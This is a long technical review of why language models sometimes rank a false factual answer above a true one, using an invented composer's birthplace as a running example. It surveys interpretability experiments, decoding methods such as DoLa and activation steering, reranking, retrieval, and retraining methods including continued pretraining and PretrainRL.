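| Model | Version | Failures | Readable by probe | Random-label control | True token wins after edit | Full answer right after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | base | 423 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 83.0 | 30.5 |
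| Llama-3.2-3B | base | 383 | 27.2 | 13.3 | 83.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | tuned | 399 | 27.8 | 11.8 | 92.2 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 358 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 84.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | base | 409 | 30.8 | 11.2 | 90.7 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | tuned | 426 | 30.3 | 10.6 | 90.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 403 | 29.3 | 14.9 | 89.3 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 369 | 30.6 | 10.0 | 87.0 | 33.9 |
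| Qwen3-0.6B | base | 434 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 47.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | base | 411 | 25.1 | 12.7 | 56.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | base | 401 | 27.7 | 11.5 | 75.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | base | 388 | 26.3 | 12.6 | 73.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | base | 377 | 27.6 | 13.5 | 85.4 | 37.1 |

In the main models, the edit moved the true token above the false one in 83% to 92% of failures, while a change of the same size in a random direction did so in at most 0.6%. The edit worked in fewer than half of the smallest Qwen3 model's failures. The false answer's lead was too large for the edit to overcome in 51% of that model's failures, compared with 14% for the largest Qwen3 model.

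Changing only the competitor's support to its typical level in successes made the true token win in at most 7.6% of failures in the main models and 5.9% in Qwen3. One likely reason is that when Vienna drops, Prague or any other city that was also ahead of Graz can still win. Making both changes worked better than raising the true token alone, especially in the smallest Qwen3 model, where the success rate rose from 47% to 67%.

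### Why the edit is not evidence of a stored fact

This edit pushes the hidden state towards Graz only because the experimenter has looked up Marrant's birthplace. The same edit aimed at Prague would probably put Prague first about as often. The comparison with random directions can't test this, because a random direction doesn't favour any particular city. The high success rates show that more support would be enough to put the true token first, but not that the model already had that support somewhere and failed to use it.

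The success rate also depends heavily on the target, because a high enough target would put almost any token first. In the base Llama-3.2-1B, the true token ranked first in 32% of failures when Ruscio and Thompson used the lower quartile of successes as the target, in 83% with the median, and in 96.5% with the upper quartile.

The edit worked no better where the answer was already readable, although it should have worked best there if it released an answer that was nearly ready. Ruscio and Thompson matched each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. When they used the logit lens to judge readability, the readable failures were less likely to be corrected in all eight main models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though the difference was clear in only five. Some of these matches are provisional because the code linked records by the wording of the question, which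 occasionally repeats. The Qwen3 experiments don't have that problem, and readable failures were less likely to be corrected there too, by 8 to 31 points.

Another limit is that the full answer was right after the edit in only 30% to 38% of failures in the main models and 21% to 37% in Qwen3 (last column of the table). Different names can share a first token, and the edit does not help the model choose the next token. These rates are still a large improvement. Before the edit, the base Llama-3.1-8B gave a correct answer, under another accepted name, in 4.5% of its failures, and the edit raised this to 38.0%.

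Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found something similar when they gave 16 instruction-tuned models the first token of the true answer as a hint. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers have at least two tokens. These results aren't directly comparable with Ruscio and Thompson's percentages, which include one-token answers, where getting the first token right completes the answer.

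In Sok and colleagues' experiments, supplying the first token of the true answer corrected about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked it below 1,000th. A high-ranked first token is therefore a better sign than a low-ranked one that the model can produce the rest of the answer, though common answers may also tend to rank high and be easy to complete.

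### Borrowing support from another wording

Ruscio and Thompson looked for the source of the true answer's support using questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another, such as with "Q:" and "A:" but not with "Question:" and "Answer:". They ran the successful prompt, copied the hidden state at its last position three-quarters of the way through the network into the failing run, and let the remaining layers finish.

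With the copied hidden state, the true token won in 56% to 89% of the failing runs in the main models and 67% to 90% in Qwen3. When the copied state came from a successful answer to a different question, the true token won in at most 12% of runs in the main models and 23% in Qwen3. The benefit must therefore depend on which question the copied state came from.

By that depth, however, the hidden state in the successful run may already encode Graz as the answer. Copying it would then supply the answer even if nothing in the failing run favored Graz. A stricter control would copy the state from a question about another composer born in Graz. If that worked equally well, the copied state would be supplying the city's name, not a link between the city and Marrant. Ruscio and Thompson's control didn't use a question with the same answer.

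They also replaced only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers. In the main models, MLP outputs from the successful run put the true token first in 50% to 90% of failing runs, compared with at most 10% for MLP outputs from a different question. Attention outputs from the successful run did so in 24% to 64%, but attention outputs from a different question worked nearly as well in several models. The effect of attention was statistically clear in only four of the 13 models, all from the Qwen families. Replacing attention and MLP outputs in the middle of the network also helped in 39% to 74% of cases, so these experiments don't identify a single source of support for the true answer.

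There are few pairs, even for the Qwen3 models, where a longer search found 60 for each model. The pairs also aren't typical errors, because by construction they all involve facts the model can produce in some format. A similar transfer would be impossible for a question the model gets wrong however it is phrased.

Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the traces of the true answer in the middle layers affect the result. In 60 readable failures per main model, they removed the true token's direction from the hidden state at the layer where the token was strongest under the logit lens. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5, making the true token about 4 to 34 times less probable relative to its competitor. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The traces therefore contribute to the final logit, even when they are too weak to make the true token rank first.

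### Whether late layers overturn a correct answer

Another explanation for such errors is that the network reaches the correct answer partway through and its last layers replace it. The best-known evidence comes from *Overthinking the Truth*, in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave older models classification tasks with either correctly or incorrectly labeled worked examples. Using the logit lens, they found that accuracy in the early layers was about the same with both kinds of examples. After a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in the base model GPT-J, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with incorrect ones.

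When the prompt contained examples with false labels, switching off the layers after the 16th raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention in those layers raised it to 47.6%, while switching off only the MLPs raised it to 38.0%. The attention in the late layers seems to have been copying false labels from the prompt. Two other base models improved much less, GPT2-XL by 2.7 percentage points and GPT-NeoX by 0.9, which was within the margin of error.

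This shows that late layers can make an answer worse, but in this case the falsehood was in the prompt. When a model gives Vienna as Marrant's birthplace, the false answer usually comes from the weights instead. The closest practical lesson is to check the worked examples in a base model's prompt, because the late layers might copy a wrong one.

*DRIFT* (2026) trained a separate detector of wrong answers on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a name that normally refers to a base model. The detectors worked best around layer 20 of 28, with an AUC of 0.877, and gradually got worse in later layers. Some information about whether an answer is correct may therefore become harder to read in the last layers. But a detector can recognize that Vienna is wrong even if the hidden state doesn't contain the correct answer, Graz, so this decline doesn't show that the model had the correct answer and lost it.

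Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, followed the scores of candidate answers through the layers of 15 models and argues that no single depth always favors the true answer most. Sometimes the true answer leads until the last layers, sometimes it is strongest near the beginning, and sometimes several candidates compete throughout. The paper's examples are weaker than its general point. One question asks whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both tequila cocktails. "Yes" leads through most of the network, and the final layers switch to "not both drinks". Ranade labels "yes" as true, but a gin and tonic contains no tequila, so with the question worded this way, the late change was a correction.

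In another example, the answer "Vestfold", a region in Norway, leads in the earliest layers before "born in Oslo" replaces it. According to Ranade's description, the question itself contains the word "Vestfold". The logit lens can show input words in early layers, so the apparent early success may be an artefact. Using a tuned lens, or asking the same question about another place, would help check this.

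*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) measures how each layer changes the probabilities and flags a layer as suspect if its change strongly opposes the previous layer's. But the direction alone doesn't distinguish harmful reversals from useful ones, since a reversal could remove a correct answer or, as the cocktail example suggests, a bad early guess.

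Some errors also appear to start early. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied 73 sound clips about which a model answered correctly when it heard the audio but wrongly when it had only its own written caption. The wrong concept typically took over at about the depth where correct answers normally emerge, and later layers did not revise it. However, the captions had left out the decisive detail, so the model was closer to guessing a missing fact than to suppressing a known one.

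These accounts may describe different kinds of errors. Ruscio and Thompson's results offer only limited support for late overturning as a general explanation. Their test could count a token as readable even if it was never the leading answer at any layer, and all three reading methods agreed on at most 16% of failures. In the pairs of prompts, copying the hidden state before the last quarter of the network usually corrected the answer, which suggests that much of the difference between success and failure on those questions had arisen by then.

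Comparing the logits of Graz and Vienna at each layer, using both lenses, for Marrant and for other composers could help tell the possibilities apart. If Graz leads in the middle layers only for Marrant and then falls behind, the late layers probably replaced a correct answer. If Graz leads there for every composer, the lens is probably biased towards it. If Vienna leads from the first layer where either city is readable, there is no earlier correct prediction to restore, though the model may still contain the fact in a form that neither lens can read.

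## Getting the true answer out without retraining

In the experiments that moved Graz to the top, the experimenter already knew the answer and pushed the hidden state towards it. A usable method has to improve the ranking when the user doesn't know the answer. Anyone can change the prompt, but reranking requires output probabilities or many samples, and changing the hidden states requires access to the weights.

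### Worked examples and several wordings

Adding worked examples to the prompt is the easiest remedy. The examples lengthen the prompt and fix the output format, but they add no information about Marrant, so if Vienna ranks first because it is a common birthplace, it will probably stay first.

Asking in several wordings addresses a different cause, which is that the model links a fact to one phrase more strongly than to another. This method runs each wording separately and takes the answer that ranks first most often. The way the results are combined matters. Of two prompts about DirectX, one led BERT to rank Intel first and the other led it to rank Microsoft, the right answer, first, so a vote ends in a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives Intel 0.225 and Microsoft 0.109, because BERT was more confident in Intel under the first prompt than in Microsoft under the second.

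Combining prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in 2019, but some of those prompts were better than the originals. Among newer models, Calderon and colleagues found no style of wording that worked better overall. A vote across wordings could still help with individual facts by correcting an error that appears in a minority of them, but not if the model defaults to Vienna in all of them.

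### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can help a model recall even a fact that takes no working out, such as a birthplace. Calderon and colleagues ran their 13 models with and without thinking, meaning text that a model writes before its answer. The models trained to reason were post-trained models from the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families. In these, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts that it had not encoded.

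Thinking helped most where recall had been weakest. With thinking, Gemini-3-Pro recalled 20.1 percentage points more of the rare facts it encoded and 11.3 points more of the popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

The range of 40% to 65% may overstate how much thinking helps. A model counts as not knowing a fact if it fails even one of four questions, so some recoveries may come from fixing a single reverse question. With eight samples per question, some facts near the 50% threshold would also pass on a second attempt without thinking. Models not trained to reason seem to have gained less. In the Gemma 3 family, which reasoned only because it was prompted to, recall failures peaked at 40% of facts without reasoning and 33% with it.

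In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps. They used post-trained models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra tokens seem to let the network do more computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

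The content of the reasoning matters too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such related facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Filler may matter more for the accuracy of a single answer. The paper reports an expected accuracy of 27.9% and 56.9% on the two question sets with ordinary reasoning. If those figures cover the same questions, filler alone produced about four-fifths of the gain.

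Related facts help only if they are true. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was right, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Keeping only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%. However, the researchers checked the facts with a web search, and a system with web access could look up the answer instead.

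Post-trained models may also need prompting to reason well about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit request to think step by step, and concluded that, by default, the models don't recall facts as well as they could.

The evidence is much weaker for base models. Liu and colleagues compared their usual prompt with a reasoning prompt on PopQA. The figures are percentages.

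| Base model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, reasoning prompt | HR@50, usual prompt | HR@50, reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05 | 10.92 | 31.60 | 32.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32 | 15.54 | 37.06 | 37.57 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.66 | 24.28 | 48.69 | 49.68 |

The prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning was unlikely to produce any, which may be why it appears to make no difference or do slight harm. Both of its worked examples go straight from the question to a short answer, and it ends with "Answer:". A base model continues the pattern it sees, so it would probably name a city at once. The nearly unchanged hit ratios fit this explanation, because written-out reasoning would have filled the lists with something other than short answers.

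Some of the numbers are also doubtful. Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 10.92% is identical to its Prob score under the same prompt, and on the Wikidata questions each of Qwen3-8B's four scores is the same under both prompts.

A fairer test would use worked examples that state a few facts about the subject before the answer. Alternatively, the model could write an encyclopedia entry about Marrant that mentions her birthplace along the way, which is closer to what it learned in pretraining. Filler text is less promising. Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies found no benefit from it, but later models benefited after training designed for the purpose.

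Reasoning also makes the ranking harder to measure, because an answer's probability now depends on the text before it:

P(answer) = sum over possible texts of P(text) × P(answer given that text)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the reasoning texts mention Marrant's lessons in Graz. After those texts, the model gives Graz a probability of 0.70 and Vienna 0.10. After all the others, it gives Graz 0.10 and Vienna 0.45. Overall, Graz has 0.28 and Vienna 0.345. Reasoning has raised Graz from 0.17, and some samples now end with the right city, but Vienna is still the most common answer. Estimating these overall probabilities takes many samples, each much longer than a bare answer.

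### Sampling many answers and choosing one

Reranking is meant for cases where the model sometimes produces the true answer but doesn't favour it. It involves sampling many answers, scoring each by some other means, and keeping the one with the highest score. Gekhman and colleagues tried this in *Inside-Out*, their 2025 study of hidden knowledge, with 1,000 samples per question from three instruction-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

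| Way of choosing | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| One sample at random | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest product of token probabilities | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, recorded answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
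| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Picking the most frequent or most probable answer gained about one point over greedy decoding. Both are ways of finding the answer the model already ranks first, so they only correct cases where greedy decoding missed it. The probe gained 2.5 points but required 1,000 samples per question and about 2,000 labelled questions for training. The comparison leaves out P(True), the output score that best ranked pairs of answers, so we can't tell whether a score that needs no training would have done as well.

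A perfect choice would have reached 44.3%. For the remaining questions, no sample was correct, and no way of reordering the samples could have helped. The chance that n samples include an answer with probability p at least once is

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample has probability p = 0.01 of giving the true answer, the chance that at least one of 1,000 samples does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. If p = 0.00001, the chance is about 1%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 300,000 samples. Even when p = 0.01, only about ten of the 1,000 samples give the true answer, so the scoring method still has to pick it out from the other 990.

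Adding the recorded answer to the list raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. This isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but for relations with a limited set of answers, the probe could score every possible answer. For example, it could score every city in a gazetteer, so Graz would be on the list even if the model didn't generate it. The list would then always include the true answer, but also thousands of false ones that might score higher by chance.

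The room for reranking in base models looks similar. In Liu and colleagues' lists for the base Llama3-8B, the true answer appeared about twice as often as it ranked first. Sampling should also be more informative in a base model than after post-training. Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each confident error in their post-trained models, and in 68.4% of cases the models repeated the same false answer. They also tested whether the spread of meanings among the samples separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, barely above chance, for instruction-tuned ones. A wide spread suggests that Vienna may be wrong, but it doesn't identify Graz as the right answer.

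In the same study, five methods that don't change the weights, including voting over samples and asking the model to correct itself, removed at most about 8% of confident errors. Asking for corrections also made some right answers wrong. Confident errors are rare in base models, so these results are poor evidence about the uncertain errors they usually make.

### Choosing between groups of spellings

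If the true answer loses because its probability is split among several spellings, a better rule is to add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings before choosing. Yeom and colleagues describe their concept mass as an analytical tool, because calculating it requires the accepted names of the true answer. On a new question, the program would have to group the candidates by meaning itself, for instance by using another language model, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. It would then print the most common spelling from the group with the largest total probability.

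Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "Vienna" and 0.02 to "Wien", but 0.17 to "Graz", 0.09 to "Graz, Austria" and 0.08 to "the city of Graz". Adding the probabilities for each city puts Graz ahead, 0.34 to 0.32.

The method takes little work when a list of candidates already exists, but the gain is likely to be small, since it corrected about a dozen of 3,000 answers from the base Llama-3.1-70B.

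### Contrasting late layers with early ones

With access to the hidden states, one can compare the model's final probabilities with those at an earlier layer. *DoLa* (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Its premise is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, which may raise the true answer's probability a great deal and still not put it first. The method therefore rewards tokens for how much they have risen:

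score = log(final probability ÷ early-layer probability)

The early-layer probabilities come from the logit lens. At each token, the program picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It keeps only tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a fraction α of the top token's, and a softmax turns their scores back into probabilities.

Suppose an early layer gives Vienna a probability of 0.10 and Graz 0.02, and the last layer gives them 0.34 and 0.17. Vienna has risen by a factor of 3.4 and Graz by 8.5, so Graz now ranks above Vienna. Without the cut-off α, a nonsense token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would rank above both. But the method works only if the early layer already gives Vienna a higher probability than Graz. If that layer gives both cities 0.001, the ratios are 340 and 170, and Vienna stays ahead.

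The method needs only one pass through the network, and the first results were impressive. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on ten models whose names usually refer to base versions. In the version of TruthfulQA used here, the model chooses the one true option from a list. In FACTOR, it chooses the factually correct continuation of a news text. The figures are percentages, with the best settings found for each model.

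| Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
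| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Only the first-generation Llama models, which the original experiments used, improved clearly on both tests. To explain this, Da Silva and colleagues examined the layers and found that true and false answers both had low probabilities until they rose sharply at the same layer. In that case, dividing by an early layer's probabilities changes nothing. The method could even favour the false answer, because it favours answers whose probabilities rise late. Huang and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B's confident errors, the false answer's lead stayed near zero for most of the network and grew in the last 15% of the layers.

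Part of the gain *DoLa* first reported came from how it scored answers. It summed the contrast scores of an answer's tokens without first converting them to probabilities with a softmax. Contrast scores can be positive, so a long answer can score higher just by having more tokens, which can't happen with log probabilities because they are never above zero. For Llama 7B, the share of probability on true options rose from 41% to 64% as first reported, but only to 52% with the softmax.

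This may also explain why Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) got a different result. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, they report that DoLa raised the base Mistral-7B from 30.8% to 35.1% on the same TruthfulQA measure, where Da Silva and colleagues found no change. They followed the original evaluation protocol. Their own method, which chooses the early layer by its attention pattern, did no better than DoLa on Mistral, at 35.0%, but it helped some Llama models on questions with several true options.

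Both tests provide the candidate answers, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions. Neither measures whether the method moves a correct but obscure birthplace from third to first among the model's answers to an open question.

### Shifting activations towards truth

Another method adds something to the hidden states as the model writes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), or ITI, looks for a direction in the network's activations that goes with factually correct statements. It needs a set of questions with answers labelled correct or incorrect, and it works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. In a common version, the shift is the difference between two averages:

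v = average head output for correct answers − average head output for incorrect answers

new head output = old head output + λ × v

The method is intended for models that carry some signal of truth that their output doesn't reflect. The number λ sets the method's strength. Once the heads and directions are known, running the method adds almost no computation.

The formula suggests a limit. If the shift reached the final hidden state unchanged, and one ignores the rescaling there, it would change the selection margin between Graz and Vienna by

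λ × (v·w_Graz − v·w_Vienna)

This expression doesn't depend on Marrant, so the shift would favor Graz equally for every composer, including those born in Vienna. An earlier shift could do better because later layers can combine it with information about the subject, but only if those layers respond to it in a way that depends on the question.

Later experiments partly support this concern. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along several such directions and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Most directions from a single domain favoured the correct answers, but the general truth direction made the results slightly worse, probably because it mixed factual accuracy with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Someone correcting birthplaces should therefore derive the direction from factual questions rather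 than from a broad collection of honest and dishonest statements.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that ITI also shifts every output with the same strength, which can spoil answers that were already right. The paper's own method steers only when a probe detects that steering is needed, and it did better on TruthfulQA. *REAL* (2025) improved ITI's scores on that test by choosing the attention heads differently.

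A stronger shift can also make a model less useful by pushing it toward vague answers, which are seldom false. For that reason, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Its method raised this score by about 17% for Llama-3-8B (a name that normally refers to the base model), and over 96% of the answers stayed informative. Several competing methods made answers less informative. This is the most encouraging result for a base model, but it again comes from TruthfulQA.

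### Retrieving a document

In retrieval, a search system finds a document about Marrant and puts it in the prompt, where the model can read that she was born in Graz. It is the only method here that reliably helps with a missing fact, but it doesn't change the model's own ranking, so the same question without the document will produce Vienna again. It requires a search and a longer prompt, and it fails if the search finds the wrong page or the page repeats the mistake. The old ranking can also interfere. Suppose the document raises the probability of Graz from 0.17 to 0.45, but also raises Vienna from 0.34 to 0.50, so Vienna still ranks first. Some decoders correct for this by favouring answers that the document made more probable, for instance by squaring the probability with the document and dividing by the probability without it. That gives Graz a score of 1.19 and Vienna 0.74. *Accept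 or Repair* (2026) compares several such decoders on post-trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, with the aim of preserving answers that the passage supports, since the same correction can overturn an answer that was already right.

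## Retraining the model to rank the true answer first

To correct the model's own ranking permanently, developers have to change the weights, usually by more training. The simplest way is continued pretraining, in which they train a finished base model on more text with the same next-token loss. To move Graz above Vienna, they would add text that gives Marrant's birthplace, and the result depends heavily on how they word that text.

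### Restating a fact in many wordings

Retraining a model on many repeats of one article works poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 with small models they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts in a fixed order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. They did better on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Using a larger model and more than a thousand passes through the text did not fix the low accuracy. When each person had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%. It was 41% with five wordings in the fixed order, and 70% with five shuffled versions of a single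 wording.

Probes suggested that models trained on one biography per person had learned to predict the employer from all the facts before it, such as the birth date and university, so a question that contained only the name didn't prompt them to recall it. In these models, a probe that read the hidden state just after the person's name identified the employer only about 1% of the time, no better than guessing. When the models were trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right almost every time. A base model could therefore complete Marrant's encyclopedia article correctly and still fail a question about her birthplace that gives only her name.

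Adding questions to the pretraining text also helped. Models trained on one biography per person, plus questions about half of the people, correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Adding rewritten biographies for some people raised accuracy even for people who had only one.

More recent work applies these ideas to full-sized models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that plain continued pretraining on a small collection of documents is ineffective. It proposes synthetic continued pretraining, in which a language model first expands the collection into a much larger one. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this with the base model Llama 3.1 8B. In its own method, Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it or linking its facts to others, and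 then writes new text in each of those ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to obscure questions based on Wikipedia and to questions about company filings.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3 | 61.5 |
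| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Each kind of generated text came to about four billion words. On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading did as well as giving the original model the right document. The model had almost certainly seen these Wikipedia articles in pretraining, so exposure alone had not been enough. But Lin and colleagues chose the training documents because they contained the answers, so the scores measure how well the model learned facts it had just been trained on. They don't show whether the model had lacked those facts before or had ranked false answers above them.

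Scaling up to more documents is harder. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text and using a 30 times higher learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of generated text covering all of Wikipedia, and it beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

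Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Mixed Training* that training on generated documents or generated questions alone stopped helping after a while, but training on an equal mixture kept helping up to 700 million tokens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model, on 265 stories and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Training on the mixture gave 67.0% accuracy, slightly better than retrieval. Adding questions about unrelated medical records also made training on the story documents more effective, which suggests that questions partly teach a model how to recall the facts that documents supply. The answers in the training data needed short explanations, because training on answers without them gave poor accuracy.

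### Damage to facts the model already knew

Training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues reported this in 2024 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and later studies have tried to explain and prevent it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on facts a model already knows, cites evidence of the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

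Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment. They asked the model each question 20 times with different worked examples, and kept only questions that it answered consistently well ("highly known") or never answered correctly ("unknown"). They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B (the name normally refers to a base model) on 8,000 questions of each kind. To measure the damage, they tested the model on highly known questions that were not in the training set.

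Accuracy on those held-out questions peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the unknown facts had caused the decline, not fine-tuning in general.

Outranked facts can also end up in the "unknown" group, because the sorting is based only on the answers a model gives. A model that always ranked Vienna first would count as not knowing Marrant's birthplace, even if it passed every test for holding the fact. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether raising an outranked fact does as much damage as teaching a missing one.

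Kaplan and colleagues traced the damage to similar names. They taught the model up to a million invented places and their countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely. At a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, but the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the model had run out of capacity, both should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

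Their explanation treats each fact as a link from a subject's hidden state to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the logit of "Greece" for Bergadena and also for places with similar hidden states:

change in an answer's logit for an old subject = effect of the update on that answer × overlap between the two subjects

Milan overlaps strongly with Bergadena, so "Greece" also gains for Milan and can eventually overtake "Italy". The theory predicts that a model will most easily lose old facts with small selection margins. Correcting hundreds of composers' birthplaces could therefore push true answers that barely ranked first into second place. Kaplan and colleagues also note that some lost facts may still be in the weights. In that case, fine-tuning would have caused the model to rank false answers above facts it still contains.

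They tested two ways to limit the damage. Updating only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. That suits a developer who wants to teach a format, but not one who wants to correct answers. The other method, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and adds a penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence between the frozen copy's probabilities and the new ones

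The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. With λ set to 1, the model learned the new facts nearly as well as before, while held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves was much less effective. Self-distillation also helped when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, where accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4.

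An option that needs fewer resources is to add a few examples of known facts late in training. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose this method, KnownPatch, and report that it reduces the problem. They also cite a finding that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts. For example, a model trained to say that Marrant was born in Graz might start to favour Graz as the birthplace of other composers.

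### How PretrainRL changes the ranking

Continued pretraining raises the true answer without singling out the false answer that beats it. PretrainRL, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, does both. Despite its name, it starts from a finished base model. It works as follows:

1. Put questions from each category, such as birthplaces, to the model and collect its probable answers by beam search.
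2. Count the answers and keep the 20 most frequent in each category. These are the model's default answers.
3. For each training question, draw five false answers at random from that list, leaving out the true one.
4. Pair each false answer with the true answer, and train on the pairs with a preference loss and the ordinary next-token loss together.

For Marrant, the pairs might include Graz against Vienna and Graz against Prague. The false answers come from the category's list, so her five pairs could omit Vienna even though the model ranks it first for her.

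The preference loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use in post-training to teach a model which of two responses people prefer. For each pair, it is

L_pref = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(true) ÷ P₀(true)) − ln(P(false) ÷ P₀(false))])

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in P relative to P₀, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1. The loss falls when the true answer becomes more probable relative to the false one than it was in the original model.

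The second term is the ordinary loss on the question followed by the true answer:

L_next = −sum of ln P(token given the tokens before it)

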